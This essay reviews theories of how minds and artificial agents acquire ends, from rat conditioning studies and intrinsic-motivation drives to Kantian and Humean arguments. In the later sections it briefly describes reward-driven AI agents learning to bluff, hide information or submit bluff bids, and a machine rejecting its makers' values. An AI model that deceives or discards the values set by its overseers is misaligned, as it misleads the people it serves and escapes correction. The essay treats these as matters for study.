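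The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson have since given cultural evolution a firmer basis. Henrich and his wife Natalie published a good example from Fiji in 2010. Pregnant and breastfeeding women there avoid sharks, moray eels and some other sea animals that they eat at other times, and these animals are among the most likely to carry dangerous toxins. The women had mostly learned the taboos from older women in their families, and few could explain them. Some said that shark would give the baby rough skin. This aversion isn't an instinct, because it comes and goes with pregnancy, and the women had not reasoned their way to it.

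Boyd, Richerson and Henrich think that people learn the content of social norms but that genes and culture evolved together. Once groups had norms, selection favoured people who were good at learning and keeping them. In 2006 the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich outlined two innate mechanisms for this. One detects norms and works out what they require, and the other motivates people to comply and to punish those who don't. In their view, people follow norms for their own sake. They point out that diners leave tips in restaurants to which they will never return, and that players in one-off, anonymous games give away more money than they have to.

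The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, agrees that norms matter but doubts that people inherit special mechanisms for them. Reading is also important and widespread, but nobody thinks people have genes specifically for it. Her evidence comes partly from experiments in which adults rated faces or pieces of music and then learned what other people thought. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, as food or money does, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. In other experiments, children aged 4 to 13 heard that a group commonly listened to one kind of music. They disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some said it wasn't allowed. If people had a mechanism dedicated to norms, children should not so easily confuse what people usually do with what they ought to do.

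Heyes proposes that children acquire norms through general learning processes, which other animals share, together with thinking skills that they build up by dealing with other people. She calls these skills "cognitive gadgets". She presents the theory as a rival to be tested, not as proven. If she is right, evolution contributes less to this part of motivation than even Boyd and his colleagues suppose, and ordinary reward learning must account for most of it. It then matters whether reward learning can make a person want anything for its own sake.

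### How a means can become an end

In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) reviews the evidence on this and finds good support for conditioned reinforcement, the process that made the sound valuable to the dog in the earlier example. In the standard experiment, a rat repeatedly sees a light and then gets food. Later it finds a lever that turns on the light but delivers no food, and it presses the lever many times. That alone proves little, since the rat may be hoping for food.

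The update rule suggests a better test. The reward is sugar water worth 1, and the learning rate is 0.3. After five pairings of light and sugar, the experimenter makes the sugar sickening without showing the light, then shows the rat the light by itself.

| Step | What follows the light | Prediction error | Stored value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Pairing 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
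| Pairing 3 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Pairing 4 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Pairing 5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Sugar makes the rat ill | no light shown | none | 0.83 |
| Light alone, first time | 0 | −0.83 | 0.58 |
| Light alone, second time | 0 | −0.58 | 0.41 |

The rule changes the light's value only when the light appears, so the illness leaves that value at 0.83. A rat that thought ahead from the light to the sugar would now expect something disgusting and leave the lever alone. If the rat presses, it wants the light even though it no longer wants the sugar.

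Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) ran this experiment in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement*, pairing the sugar water with lithium chloride to make it sickening, and the rats still worked for the cue. Burke, Franz and colleagues got the same result with flavoured pellets in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*. Rats that had become ill after eating the pellets, and now refused them, responded more for one second of the cue than for a control cue. Illness made no significant difference, but that experiment used only eleven rats and could have missed a modest effect.

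Burke and colleagues also created a cue that predicted a pellet's flavour but added no information about how good the pellet was, and rats worked for this cue too. In a companion study, rats did not work for the cue at all after the pellet was made sickening. So a cue can attract an animal by reminding it of a particular food, in which case the cue is still a means to that food, or by producing a general good feeling that no longer depends on the food. An ordinary cue probably attracts in both ways.

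Robert Rescorla taught rats that a light predicted food and then, with no food present, that a tone predicted the light. When he later devalued the food, the rats stopped reacting to the light but kept reacting to the tone. Rigoli infers that the tone's value had become fully independent of the food. If so, the more steps of learning separate something from an innate reward, the less its value depends on that reward.

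Rescorla's rats may instead have acquired a habit of reacting to the tone, in which case they need not have wanted it. According to the University of Alberta's *Study 5*, Ross Rizley and Rescorla found in 1972 that extinguishing the reaction to a first cue had no effect on the reaction to a second, and concluded that the animal had connected the second cue directly with a response. Nobody has yet tested whether rats would work for such a tone after the food has lost its value.

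Other results are mixed. Holland (2005), in *Amount of training effects in representation-mediated food aversion learning*, found that rats reacted less to a food signal once the food had made them ill, however long they had trained. Some rats approach and handle a lever that signals food, while others go to where the food arrives. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that only the attraction to the lever persists after the sugar is made sickening. Amaya, Stott and Smith (2020), in *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*, found that this attraction can weaken too, depending on the setting in which the food loses its value. The rats in the earlier lever study fell ill in their home cages, as did those of Burke and colleagues, so some may not have connected the illness with the test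 chamber. This can't fully explain the results, since the companion study shows that an aversion can affect lever pressing.

Learned aversions seem to follow the same pattern. Rats avoid a lever that produces a cue for electric shock, and they prefer options that produce a signal of safety. Rigoli suggests that evolution favoured learning such preferences and aversions because it saves thought. Working out how every action might eventually lead to food or pain is as impractical as working out a whole game of chess, and it's easier to treat a reliably useful thing, such as money, as good in itself.

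### Taking over what someone else wants

In Rigoli's other mechanism, imitative incentive learning, a person infers what somebody else wants and starts to want it too. This needs no reward, so a child can come to care about a church or a football without being fed each time she sees one.

Rigoli starts from Albert Bandura's 1961 experiment with a doll. Children who had watched an adult attack the doll were later more aggressive towards it than children who had watched nobody, though the adult had gained nothing from the attack. Some psychologists explain such imitation as automatic copying of movements, and others as a way to bond with the person being imitated. Rigoli thinks neither explanation covers cases where the imitator is alone and pursues the other person's aim with different movements.

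He then rejects most of the experiments that might seem to prove the point. In a 2004 study, reading about somebody trying to earn money made people pursue money harder, but only if they already cared about it. In another study, people's own choices shifted towards a stranger's after they had chosen on his behalf. But they had been told each time what he preferred, and his approval may have worked as an ordinary reward. Anis Najar and colleagues removed that feedback in 2020 and found that people still came to favour symbols they had seen someone else choose. But the symbols paid money, so the observers may just have learned which one paid better.

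Rigoli's best evidence comes from children aged three to five, whom Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek studied in 2008. At first, giving the children a plastic disc for each correct answer did not improve their performance. After they watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children did to get them, the discs did improve it. Rigoli concludes that the disc had become an end in itself. That conclusion may be premature, because a child who sees others collecting discs could suspect that discs are good for something, or dislike being left out, and no one had a way to devalue whatever she was hoping for.

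### Abstract ends, and ends that fade

All these experiments used lights, tones, symbols or plastic discs. Culture also teaches people to respect tradition or be humble, and Rigoli says nobody knows how such abstractions become ends in themselves. He conjectures that when a boy wins approval for attending services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying his parents, each of these becomes rewarding in itself. His brain then extracts what they have in common, "respecting tradition", and he starts to seek that in new situations. No experiment has tested this. The conjecture also doesn't explain why the boy would care about the principle. Ordinary generalisation seems enough for him to get from the examples to the principle, but he could recognise that it fits them without caring about it.

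It is also unclear whether telling people to value something can make it an end. They may comply only to please whoever told them.

More is known about how acquired ends fade. A cue that keeps coming without the reward, like the sound the dog hears, gradually loses its effect. In other kinds of conditioning, the old reaction often returns in a different place or after some time, so the learning has not been erased. Whether acquired ends return in this way is an open question. People's ethical values, at least, seem to form mostly in childhood and adolescence and then change little, except perhaps after upheavals in their lives.

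There are therefore two tests of whether something is wanted as an end. The light passes the first, because the rat still wants the light after it has stopped wanting the sugar. The light fails the second, stricter test, because the rat eventually stops wanting it if nothing rewarding ever follows. Mathematics would have to pass both tests to be an end for the mathematician who keeps working without a prize.

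### Whether culture only redirects innate drives

Someone who holds the evolutionary view can accept nearly all of this evidence and still deny that culture creates any motivation. Rats came to like the light only because they already liked sugar. Children learn from other people because they are born caring about them. Rigoli himself includes social motives among the innate ones, because very young children in every culture studied seek closeness and joint activity with adults. If people are also born with a tendency to imitate and a wish for approval, such as the one Byrnes tries to explain, then traditions seem only to teach them how to get what they already wanted. Even the brain data that Heyes cites against a specialized mechanism for norms show that agreeing with others is rewarding. On this view, a woman who fasts in Lent wants to belong, and she learned from her church that fasting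 is a way to belong.

An acquired end can outlast the reward that formed it. Suppose a man grows up in a family that never eats pork. He later loses his faith, his parents die, and he settles among people who eat it every week and would be happier if he joined them. He still finds the idea repellent. His need for approval may explain how the aversion began, but it now gives him a reason to eat pork. Calling the aversion a redirected wish for approval describes its history, not what he wants today. The Parkinson experiment shows the same separation in the laboratory. The rat came to want the light because of the sugar, but it still wants the light after it has stopped wanting sugar.

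A nativist could still say that the man is seeking the approval of parents he remembers. That saves the theory, but a drive that the imagined opinion of the dead can satisfy does little to limit what a person may want. Extinction is a better objection. If unsupported ends fade in people as they do in rats, then culture has to keep reinforcing the wants it has taught by satisfying innate drives. The stability of adult values counts against this, though not decisively, since most adults go on living among people who approve of the values they grew up with. It would help to devalue the original reward in experiments on people and then wait to see whether the want lasts, but researchers have hardly begun to do this. Rigoli notes that they have not applied even the devaluation test to children who learn to like a cue by watching others.

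Culture needs innate drives to work on, but those drives leave much of what people come to want undetermined. Babies with similar drives can grow up to be horrified by pork, by beef or by neither.

### What a machine would need

An artificial agent that got its ends this way would need some built-in rewards that respond to people, and a way of learning that lets it keep valuing things after they stop leading to reward. An agent that always planned from its original reward function would treat everything else as a means and drop it once it stopped being useful. According to Rigoli, animals don't do this because it takes more computation than they can manage, so a machine with plenty of computing power might have less reason to acquire ends at all. Agents that store values, as many reinforcement learners do, would behave more like the rats, but their engineers would usually regard a value that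 no longer matched its reward as an error to correct.

Above all, the agent would need somebody to learn from. According to the review *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual*, Hayek held that the rules behind law and trade are too complex for any single brain to reproduce. Isolated groups have not rebuilt a lost culture in a generation. A machine might be able to learn from the enormous written record of human life instead, if reading about wants can produce wants. Without living teachers or such a record, it would have to get its goals from its own experience, guided by whatever drives it started with, or from reasoning.

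## The view that a few general drives are enough

Some researchers think a machine without teachers or books could get most of what it needs from the world around it, starting with only a few simple drives. They argue that an agent pursuing even a simple objective in a complicated environment has to learn a great deal and will end up doing many different things.

### One reward in a complicated world

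In *Reward is enough*, four DeepMind researchers (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) put the idea most boldly, proposing that every ability people count as intelligence can arise because it helps an agent collect reward. A squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger has to tell good nuts from bad, bury them, remember where they are and mislead other squirrels about the spot, so it needs no separate reward for memory or deception. The researchers' main evidence came from games. AlphaZero, rewarded only for winning, discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead.

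"Reward Is Enough" also argues that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal". Suppose an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. It would have to recognise pebbles, find beaches and learn how tides move stones. In time it might invent machines for quarrying, persuade people to help, or found a company.

This hypothesis concerns abilities and barely addresses ends. The pebble collector acquires a hundred skills and a company, but it still wants pebbles. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless", because the argument mostly consisted of finding known abilities consistent with it. His complaint is partly fair, since one can invent a reward that any given behaviour maximises, as Silver and colleagues noted. But they made the stronger claim that an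 agent rewarded for one thing develops other abilities that nobody asked for. AlphaZero supports this claim within a board game.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accepted that reward can drive learning but denied that it can be a single number. Silver and colleagues had said that one number can represent several objectives as a weighted sum. Suppose a bird must choose one nest site. Site A scores 10 for food and 0 for safety, site B scores 0 and 10, and site C scores 4 for each. A bird that needs some of both should choose C. But with any weights that add up to 1, C scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5, so the weighted sum never picks C. Scoring each site by the lower of its two scores would pick C and still produce one number, so the example counts against weighted sums more than against single numbers. However, if food and safety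 both vary continuously, no single number can represent a rule that ranks sites by safety and uses food only to break ties.

Vamplew and colleagues also pointed out that animals regulate many things separately. To regulate salt alone, the body uses taste, signals from digestion and detectors in the blood. An area at the front of the brain may put food, drink and other goods on a common scale, but the value of each changes with thirst and hunger.

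Byrnes's essay *Reward Is Not Enough* describes a case where two tasks need different reward signals. A young songbird learns its song from reward for singing well, but it also has to decide how to divide its time between practising and looking for food. Practice should be most attractive when the singing is still bad. If reward for good singing governs both the learning and this decision, the worst singers have the least reason to practise. His solution is to send different reward signals to different parts of the brain.

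Vamplew and colleagues accepted that an agent with one external reward might build several internal signals for itself. But the agent would have to modify its own structure to do this, and they thought engineers would do better to supply the signals directly.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

Pebbles are an arbitrary thing to reward. Other researchers have looked for drives that would be useful in almost any world, and the one they have tried most often is curiosity. A common version pays the agent for surprise:

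$$r_t = -\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is what the agent sees, $a_t$ is what it does, and $\phi$ turns the next scene into a simplified description. The agent's model predicts this description, and $p$ is the probability it gave to what happened. The reward is larger when that probability is lower. As the model improves, familiar places stop producing reward and the agent moves on.

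In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran agents with curiosity as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents saw neither the score nor any signal that a game had ended, so dying was just another event. They avoided it anyway, because death sent them back to an opening scene that they could already predict. The best version scored more points than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the pattern of bricks gets more complicated the longer the ball stays in play, so a curious agent learns to keep it there. With 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. running in parallel, an agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and beat bosses. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other learned to keep up such long rallies that they broke the game's emulator.

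The experiments are eight years old, and random play is an easy baseline to beat. Burda and colleagues also suspected that the games had helped, because designers show new sights to players who do well. Novelty doesn't always bring points, though, and in games such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

Another flaw in rewarding surprise is that random events remain surprising however much the agent learns. Even a perfect predictor receives $-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{2}$, or 1 bit, for every toss of a fair coin, whereas a corridor gives no reward once the agent knows where it leads. A television that jumps at random to any of 1,024 channels gives 10 bits at every press of the button, so an agent with the remote control may never leave it.

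Burda and colleagues built this trap into a maze of nine rooms, with a reward only in the room farthest from the start. Agents that learned from that reward alone never found it, whereas agents that were also curious usually learned to reach it every time. When the experimenters added a television whose channel the agent could change, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably after a long time.

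Schmidhuber encountered the problem in 1991 and addressed it by rewarding the agent for improving its predictions. Another remedy is to reward the agent for visiting places it has seldom been. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that counting visits reliably avoids the problem in small grids but is not feasible in many larger worlds, where almost every scene is new.

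### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005 that an agent should seek control. They called their measure empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much one can learn about the actions $A$ from the later state $S'$ alone. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing the actions, so $\mathcal{E}(s)$ measures the control the agent could have from state $s$, even if it never uses that control.

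In a grid where moves always succeed, *Empowerment* (2013) calculates an agent's empowerment as the logarithm of the number of squares it can reach. Suppose an agent can move north, east, south or west, or stay put, and looks one step ahead. In the centre it can reach five squares, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. Against one wall it can reach four squares, which gives 2 bits, and in a corner three, which gives 1.58. Looking five steps ahead in a 10 × 10 maze, the agent can reach between 11 and 46 squares depending on where it stands, so its empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits.

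An agent with this drive leaves corners and dead ends. If its energy supply can run out, it also keeps itself fed, because a starved agent can reach only the square it is on, and $\log_2 1$ is 0. It is not drawn to the noisy television, because if every button leads to an equally random channel, the buttons give it no control.

Supporters of empowerment have long conjectured that it prepares an agent for whatever goals come later. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, proved part of this. They separate potential empowerment, the control available from a state, from effective empowerment, the control an agent actually exercises. A hiker on a summit with trails down every side has high potential empowerment, and uses it by walking down one of them. In worlds with a limited number of separate states, potential empowerment guarantees a minimum ability to adapt to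 a new task if the possible tasks are spread evenly in all directions.

Neither condition is easy to meet outside a simulation. In a continuous world, a state can offer unlimited control but almost no advantage. An agent that can set a dial to any of a billion positions has about 30 bits of control, but it gains little if all the positions lead to nearly the same reward. The guarantee also fails when some tasks are more likely than others, as they are for any animal that has to eat. As far as Ji and colleagues know, nobody has yet maximised potential empowerment at scale in complex continuous worlds. The methods that do scale train agents to exercise control, not to look for states that offer it.

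### Keeping the future open

Empowered agents tend to find a good spot and stay near it. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, wanted an objective that would keep an agent moving. Under their maximum occupancy principle, the agent tries to take as many different paths through the future as it can. The value of a state is

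$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(\alpha H(A \mid s_t) + \beta H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\right]$$

$H$ is entropy, which is zero when only one thing can happen and largest when many things are equally likely. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much varied actions count, and $\beta$ sets how much varied results count. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes this principle as reversing the usual view that curiosity evolved because it leads to reward. Under the principle, the agent seeks reward so that it can go on living and exploring.

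The formula has no term for food or death, but once the agent can run out of energy, it acts as if both mattered. Let $\alpha$ be 1, $\beta$ be 0 and $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the agent choose freely among five actions at every step. Each step is then worth $\ln 5$, or 1.61, and the whole future is worth 1.61 / (1 − 0.9), or 16.1. A dead agent can only stay where it is, so its future is worth 0. Suppose the agent will starve unless it takes the one action of the five that leads to a lasting supply of food. The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\gamma V(s')}$, which is about 1.95 million for the step to the food and 1 for each of the others. The agent therefore misses the food about two times in a million.

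In the experiments, an agent in a grid of four rooms, with a little food in each, visited all the rooms and headed straight for food when its energy ran low. A second agent, rewarded for eating, stayed near one food source most of the time, even though the experimenters had made some of its moves random so that it lived about as long as the first. In another grid, a mouse led a cat around an obstacle to get at the food behind it, going clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded only for being alive went clockwise 90 percent of the time. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin without being instructed to.

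*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) made the problem harder by hiding whether a source had food until the agent reached it. In a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in opposite corners, the occupancy agent kept switching between the two. An agent built on active inference, a theory in which agents act to reach preferred states and reduce uncertainty, mostly stayed around one source, and the agent driven by empowerment also settled at one. This is a fair demonstration of varied behaviour, but only in a very small world.

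The results look playful and goal-directed to the human eye, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say. The agent behaves in many different ways because it pursues its one end in a world with cats and hunger, and it goes to the food only as a means to that end. In the grid worlds, the experimenters computed the best policy exactly, so the agent always acts on its original objective and never comes to want anything else, whereas the rats came to want the light.

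### Set points

Hunger and thirst seem to work differently from all of these, because they stop when the animal has had enough. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, start from what they call the reward paradox: since an animal's rewards arise inside it, the animal must itself work out what its sensations are worth. Their solution updates Hull's idea of drive reduction. The animal has a desired level, or set point, for each thing it needs, and reward is the amount by which an event brings it closer:

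$$r = \lVert \theta^* - \theta \rVert - \lVert \theta^* - \theta' \rVert$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the set point, $\theta$ the present state and $\theta'$ the state after the event. Suppose a monkey is one unit short of food and three units short of water. Its distance from the set point is √(1² + 3²), or 3.16. A unit of water reduces that to 2.24, a reward of 0.93, while a unit of food reduces it only to 3, a reward of 0.16. For a monkey already at the set point, the same water would overshoot and give a reward of −1. A fixed table of rewards for food and water could not vary with the monkey's state in this way.

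Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also form set points for things like financial stability, moral worth and professional status, and try to keep all of them in balance. This would explain why people work hard to finish a puzzle or a race with no prize, and why they sometimes finish a project that they know will lose money. Having proved the theorem could be one of the mathematician's set points, with each completed step bringing her closer to it. The theory explains well how this set point would produce reward once she had it, but it is much less clear how she acquired it, beyond the suggestion that people form new set points as they learn.

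### Whether control explains what people want

Jacob Cannell, who writes about artificial intelligence and the brain, claims that empowerment and curiosity explain most human motivation. He treats the two together because control helps an agent learn and knowledge gives it control. He argues that a baby has no concept of death, but that a child with a general drive for control will see death as terrible as soon as she understands it, because it removes every option. He gives the same explanation for play, the pursuit of status, and how quickly people learn that money is valuable. He expects any powerful AI to need such drives too, because the real world has no running score like an Atari game's, and an agent that waits for a rare reward has nothing to learn from in the meantime.

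Byrnes accepted the point about death and said he should have used bodily injury as his example of an innate concern. But he does not think control can explain revenge. He argues that people sometimes pursue revenge even when it wrecks everything else they care about, because they crave it rather than because they once worked out that a reputation for revenge is useful. Cannell replied that revenge is what planning looks like in an angry person, and that anger is innate. This is a large concession, since it adds anger to the general drives. They still disagree about how many such additional drives there are and how much they explain. They also disagree about status. Cannell explains the desire for status by the desire for power, while Byrnes thinks people often want power because they want others to admire them. Byrnes also thinks any curious agent able to plan would seek control as a means,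 without a separate drive for it.

Empowerment, the drive to keep many options open, explains why people want money, health and freedom, which are useful for almost any purpose. It is worse at explaining the purposes people use them for. A monk who takes vows of poverty and obedience deliberately gives up options. A mathematician who spends seven years on one proof also gives up many options. She would carry on even without a prize, so the opportunities a famous proof might bring don't fully explain her choice.

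### Learning without human data

In their 2025 essay on the era of experience, Silver and Sutton argued that AI systems that imitate people will run short of useful human data and can't get far beyond what people already know. They imagined a system that had learned to reason from human thought of 5,000 years ago. It might explain physical events by spirits, and it couldn't find out that it was wrong without testing its ideas against the world. AlphaProof, one of their examples, still began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people before generating about 100 million more through trial and error. They wanted rewards to come from measured effects in the world, with users guiding which effects count.

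Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has taken a strict version of this view. Kahn reports that it raised 1.1 billion dollars in April 2026, the largest seed round ever in Europe. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin's announcement of an investment by the venture capital firm Sequoia, summarizes the approach as "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent is to learn everything, from motor skills to scientific discoveries, through the consequences of its own actions in "a world built to teach it". The announcement does not name a reward, but Kahn describes the method as trial and error in pursuit of a reward set by whoever trains the model.

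Sutton founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. In a 2026 Sequoia interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they said the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation of it, so an agent must keep learning for as long as it runs. The weights of current language models stop changing once the models are deployed. Oak Lab hopes to produce much better methods for continual learning within a couple of years. Its long-term target is a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, which Javed conceded is impossible with current memory chips but thought feasible in five to ten years. Oak Lab is less strict than Ineffable about human data. Javed said encountering human culture should be part of an agent's experience, and Sutton saw nothing wrong with prior knowledge as long as learning continues.

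### What the designer still writes

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call their agents reward-free because the agents get no reward for particular outcomes. But each moment still has a number, based on entropy, that the agents try to maximise, and people chose that measure. The other general drives also depend on decisions that people make.

| Drive | What the designer chooses |
|---|---|
| Curiosity | which features of a scene the agent predicts |
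| Empowerment | how far ahead it looks, and which parts of the future count |
| Maximum occupancy | the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the discount factor, and the energy limits and deadly states in simulated worlds |
| Homeostatic reward | what to regulate, the first set points, and how to combine the distances |

What an agent with a general drive does depends on how the drive is set up. Curiosity about raw pixels worked badly in every environment where Burda and colleagues tried it. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" selects the parts of the future state that an agent tries to control, so two agents with the same formula can seek quite different things. A larger $\beta$ made the occupancy agent enter a room where its moves had random results, and a longer planning horizon made it leave.

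Curiosity and control help with almost any goal, so an agent might come to pursue them as means without the designer writing them in, but only if it already has a goal. The designer therefore has to write something, though it can be very short. Each formula above fits on one line, whereas Byrnes guessed that human reward circuitry would take thousands of lines. Having to write one line is consistent with claiming only that a small start is enough.

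### Competence without care

Vamplew and colleagues noticed how much the pebble collector resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up every resource to make paperclips. Silver and colleagues had presented the collector as a success, and they offered no reward that would keep an AI in line with human interests. They also listed bluffing and hiding information among the skills that reward can teach. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of software that trades a household's spare solar power and might learn to submit bluff bids because they are profitable.

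Cannell calls curiosity and empowerment completely unsafe by themselves and wants designers to add something like empathy, which he thinks is partly innate in people. Byrnes wants this too, but he thinks it is difficult to work out how to do it, and he fears that some designers will leave empathy out just to see what happens.

In the experiment that comes closest to showing care, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put an agent in a grid with a pet that moved at random and a lever that opened and closed a fence. With $\beta$ at 0, the fence was open about half the time and the pet mostly stayed on the side where it had started. With $\beta$ at 1, the agent left the fence open almost all the time, which reduced the variety of its own actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. But the agent gains only from not knowing where the pet will go next. It would give the same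 freedom to a ball that rolled about at random, and a contented pet asleep in a corner would add nothing to the agent's reward. In Byrnes's proposed circuit for compassion, the reward depends on whether the other person seems pleased. The occupancy formula has no such term, so someone would have to add one.

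## The view that a mind can reason its way to new ends

An agent built on curiosity or control cares about other people only if a designer adds a term for that to its reward. Rationalists think a mind can add some ends by itself. On their view, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, reasoning about what to do can create a new motive as well as find ways to satisfy an existing one.

### Reasons that do not depend on wanting anything

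In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant separated rules that apply only to people who want some result ("take the early coach if you want to arrive by noon") from rules that apply to everyone, which he called categorical. He proposed testing for categorical rules by considering whether a person could act on a policy and also will that everybody act on it. In one of his examples, a man who needs money promises to repay a loan, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and his own would not get him the loan. The man therefore has a reason not to make the promise, and it doesn't depend on sympathy for the lender or fear of getting caught.

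This bears on motivation only if the reason can move him. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant imagined a ruler who orders a man, on pain of death, to give false evidence against an honourable person. The man may not dare to say that he would refuse, but he must admit that he could. Kant inferred that awareness of duty can outweigh every inclination, even the love of life. He held that reason itself produces the feeling involved, which he called respect for the moral law. Near the end of the *Groundwork*, he wrote that human reason cannot explain how it does this.

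Kant thought that without this capacity a person would be a kind of machine. *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)* quotes his comparison of such a will to a turnspit, a clockwork device for roasting meat that turns by itself once somebody has wound it up. Totschnig draws the same contrast for modern machines in *Fully autonomous AI* (2019). Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it works out how to drive safely to a destination, whereas Kant's autonomy includes deciding what to aim at.

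The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard tried to explain what Kant had left unexplained in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and *Self-Constitution* (2009). She starts from self-consciousness. A thirsty dog just drinks, but a thirsty woman can notice her thirst and ask whether to drink, perhaps because the water belongs to someone else. Once she has asked, being thirsty is no longer enough to make her drink, and she has to decide whether her thirst is a good enough reason. If she decides that it is, she commits herself to treating it as a reason in similar cases too, and that commitment is a principle. If she had no principles and her strongest impulse always took over, her body would move, but Korsgaard thinks the movements would not be anyone's actions. She concludes that an agent has to give herself principles in order to act at all.

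Korsgaard then tries to get from the need for principles to a particular end. In her view, people draw their principles from identities they value, such as being a mother, a citizen or a mathematician. A woman can give up almost any one of these, but she can't live without any, because she is a creature who needs reasons, an identity Korsgaard calls her humanity. Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything implicitly values her own humanity, and must value other people's as well because people can share reasons. If the argument works, reasoning can lead a selfish person to care about strangers.

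The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen apply a related idea to machines in "Existentialist risk and value misalignment". They define artificial general intelligence as matching people in all or many intellectual domains. People can make what the two call existential choices, which change what they most deeply value. Tubert and Tiehen argue that a machine would need this capacity to have all of human intelligence, but could then use it to reject the values its makers had given it. Reid Blackman, in *Existentialist Risk*, an episode of his podcast with the two philosophers, puts their conclusion more bluntly, saying that it is impossible to align such a machine with human morals.

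Their inspiration is existentialism, whose best-known example comes from a 1945 lecture by Jean-Paul Sartre. During the war, a student had to choose between joining the Free French forces in England and staying with his mother, who had only him to live for. Sartre found no rule that could decide the question and told him that he was free and had to choose. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor objected that the student faced a dilemma only because both claims had a hold on him before he chose. He already loved his mother and wanted to fight, so he chose between two ends he already had and did not create a new one.

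### The regress

The opponents' argument has six steps:

1. Reasoning about facts tells an agent what is the case and what each action would lead to. It doesn't, by itself, make the agent want any of those results.
2. To choose an end for a reason, an agent needs a standard that makes some candidates better than others.
3. A standard that moves an agent to prefer one thing to another is already an end, or contains one.
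4. So an agent that chose its first end for a reason would need to have an end before its first one, which is a contradiction.
5. If the agent picks without a standard, its end comes from chance or from whatever mechanism did the picking.
6. So no mind can reason its way to a first end, and any end that reasoning adds rests on others that the mind got in some other way.

Suppose a machine knows the contents of every library but has no ends, and someone asks it to choose between proving theorems and growing roses. It can work out that theorems last longer and that roses smell better. Neither fact helps it choose unless it cares about permanence or scent. It could look for the best standard to use, but it would need another standard to judge which is best, and then another to justify that one.

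David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason only works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what he owes, but the sum would not move him to pay if he didn't care about the debt. Likewise, knowing that one thing causes another does not move someone who is indifferent to both. Hume allowed that a desire can be unreasonable when it rests on a mistake, such as a wish to eat fruit that turns out to be rotten. But he saw nothing contrary to reason in preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He thought people believe otherwise because some passions, such as kindness to children, are so calm that they pass for reason.

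Bernard Williams, an English moral philosopher, argued in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979) that deliberation can change what a person wants, but only by starting from their existing motivations. Deliberation can correct errors, as when a man who wants a gin and tonic learns that the bottle he thought held gin contains petrol, and so that he has no reason to drink from it. It can also work out what would make for a good evening, and imagining a future vividly enough can produce a new desire or remove an old one. Williams tested his view on Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, who hates everything about military life but whose family of soldiers urge him to join the army. Williams argued that if no sound deliberation leads from what Owen cares about to joining the army, his family are wrong to say that he has a reason to enlist.

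In "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), Korsgaard agreed with Williams that a reason must connect with something in the agent. But she argued that if being rational includes the capacity to be moved by principles like Kant's, then every rational person has that capacity among her existing motivations, and deliberation can start from it. I take this to be a fair reply to Williams, whose argument shows that there must be a starting point but leaves open what it is. The reply doesn't show that an empty mind could reason its way to ends, since such a mind would need the capacity to be moved by a principle from the start.

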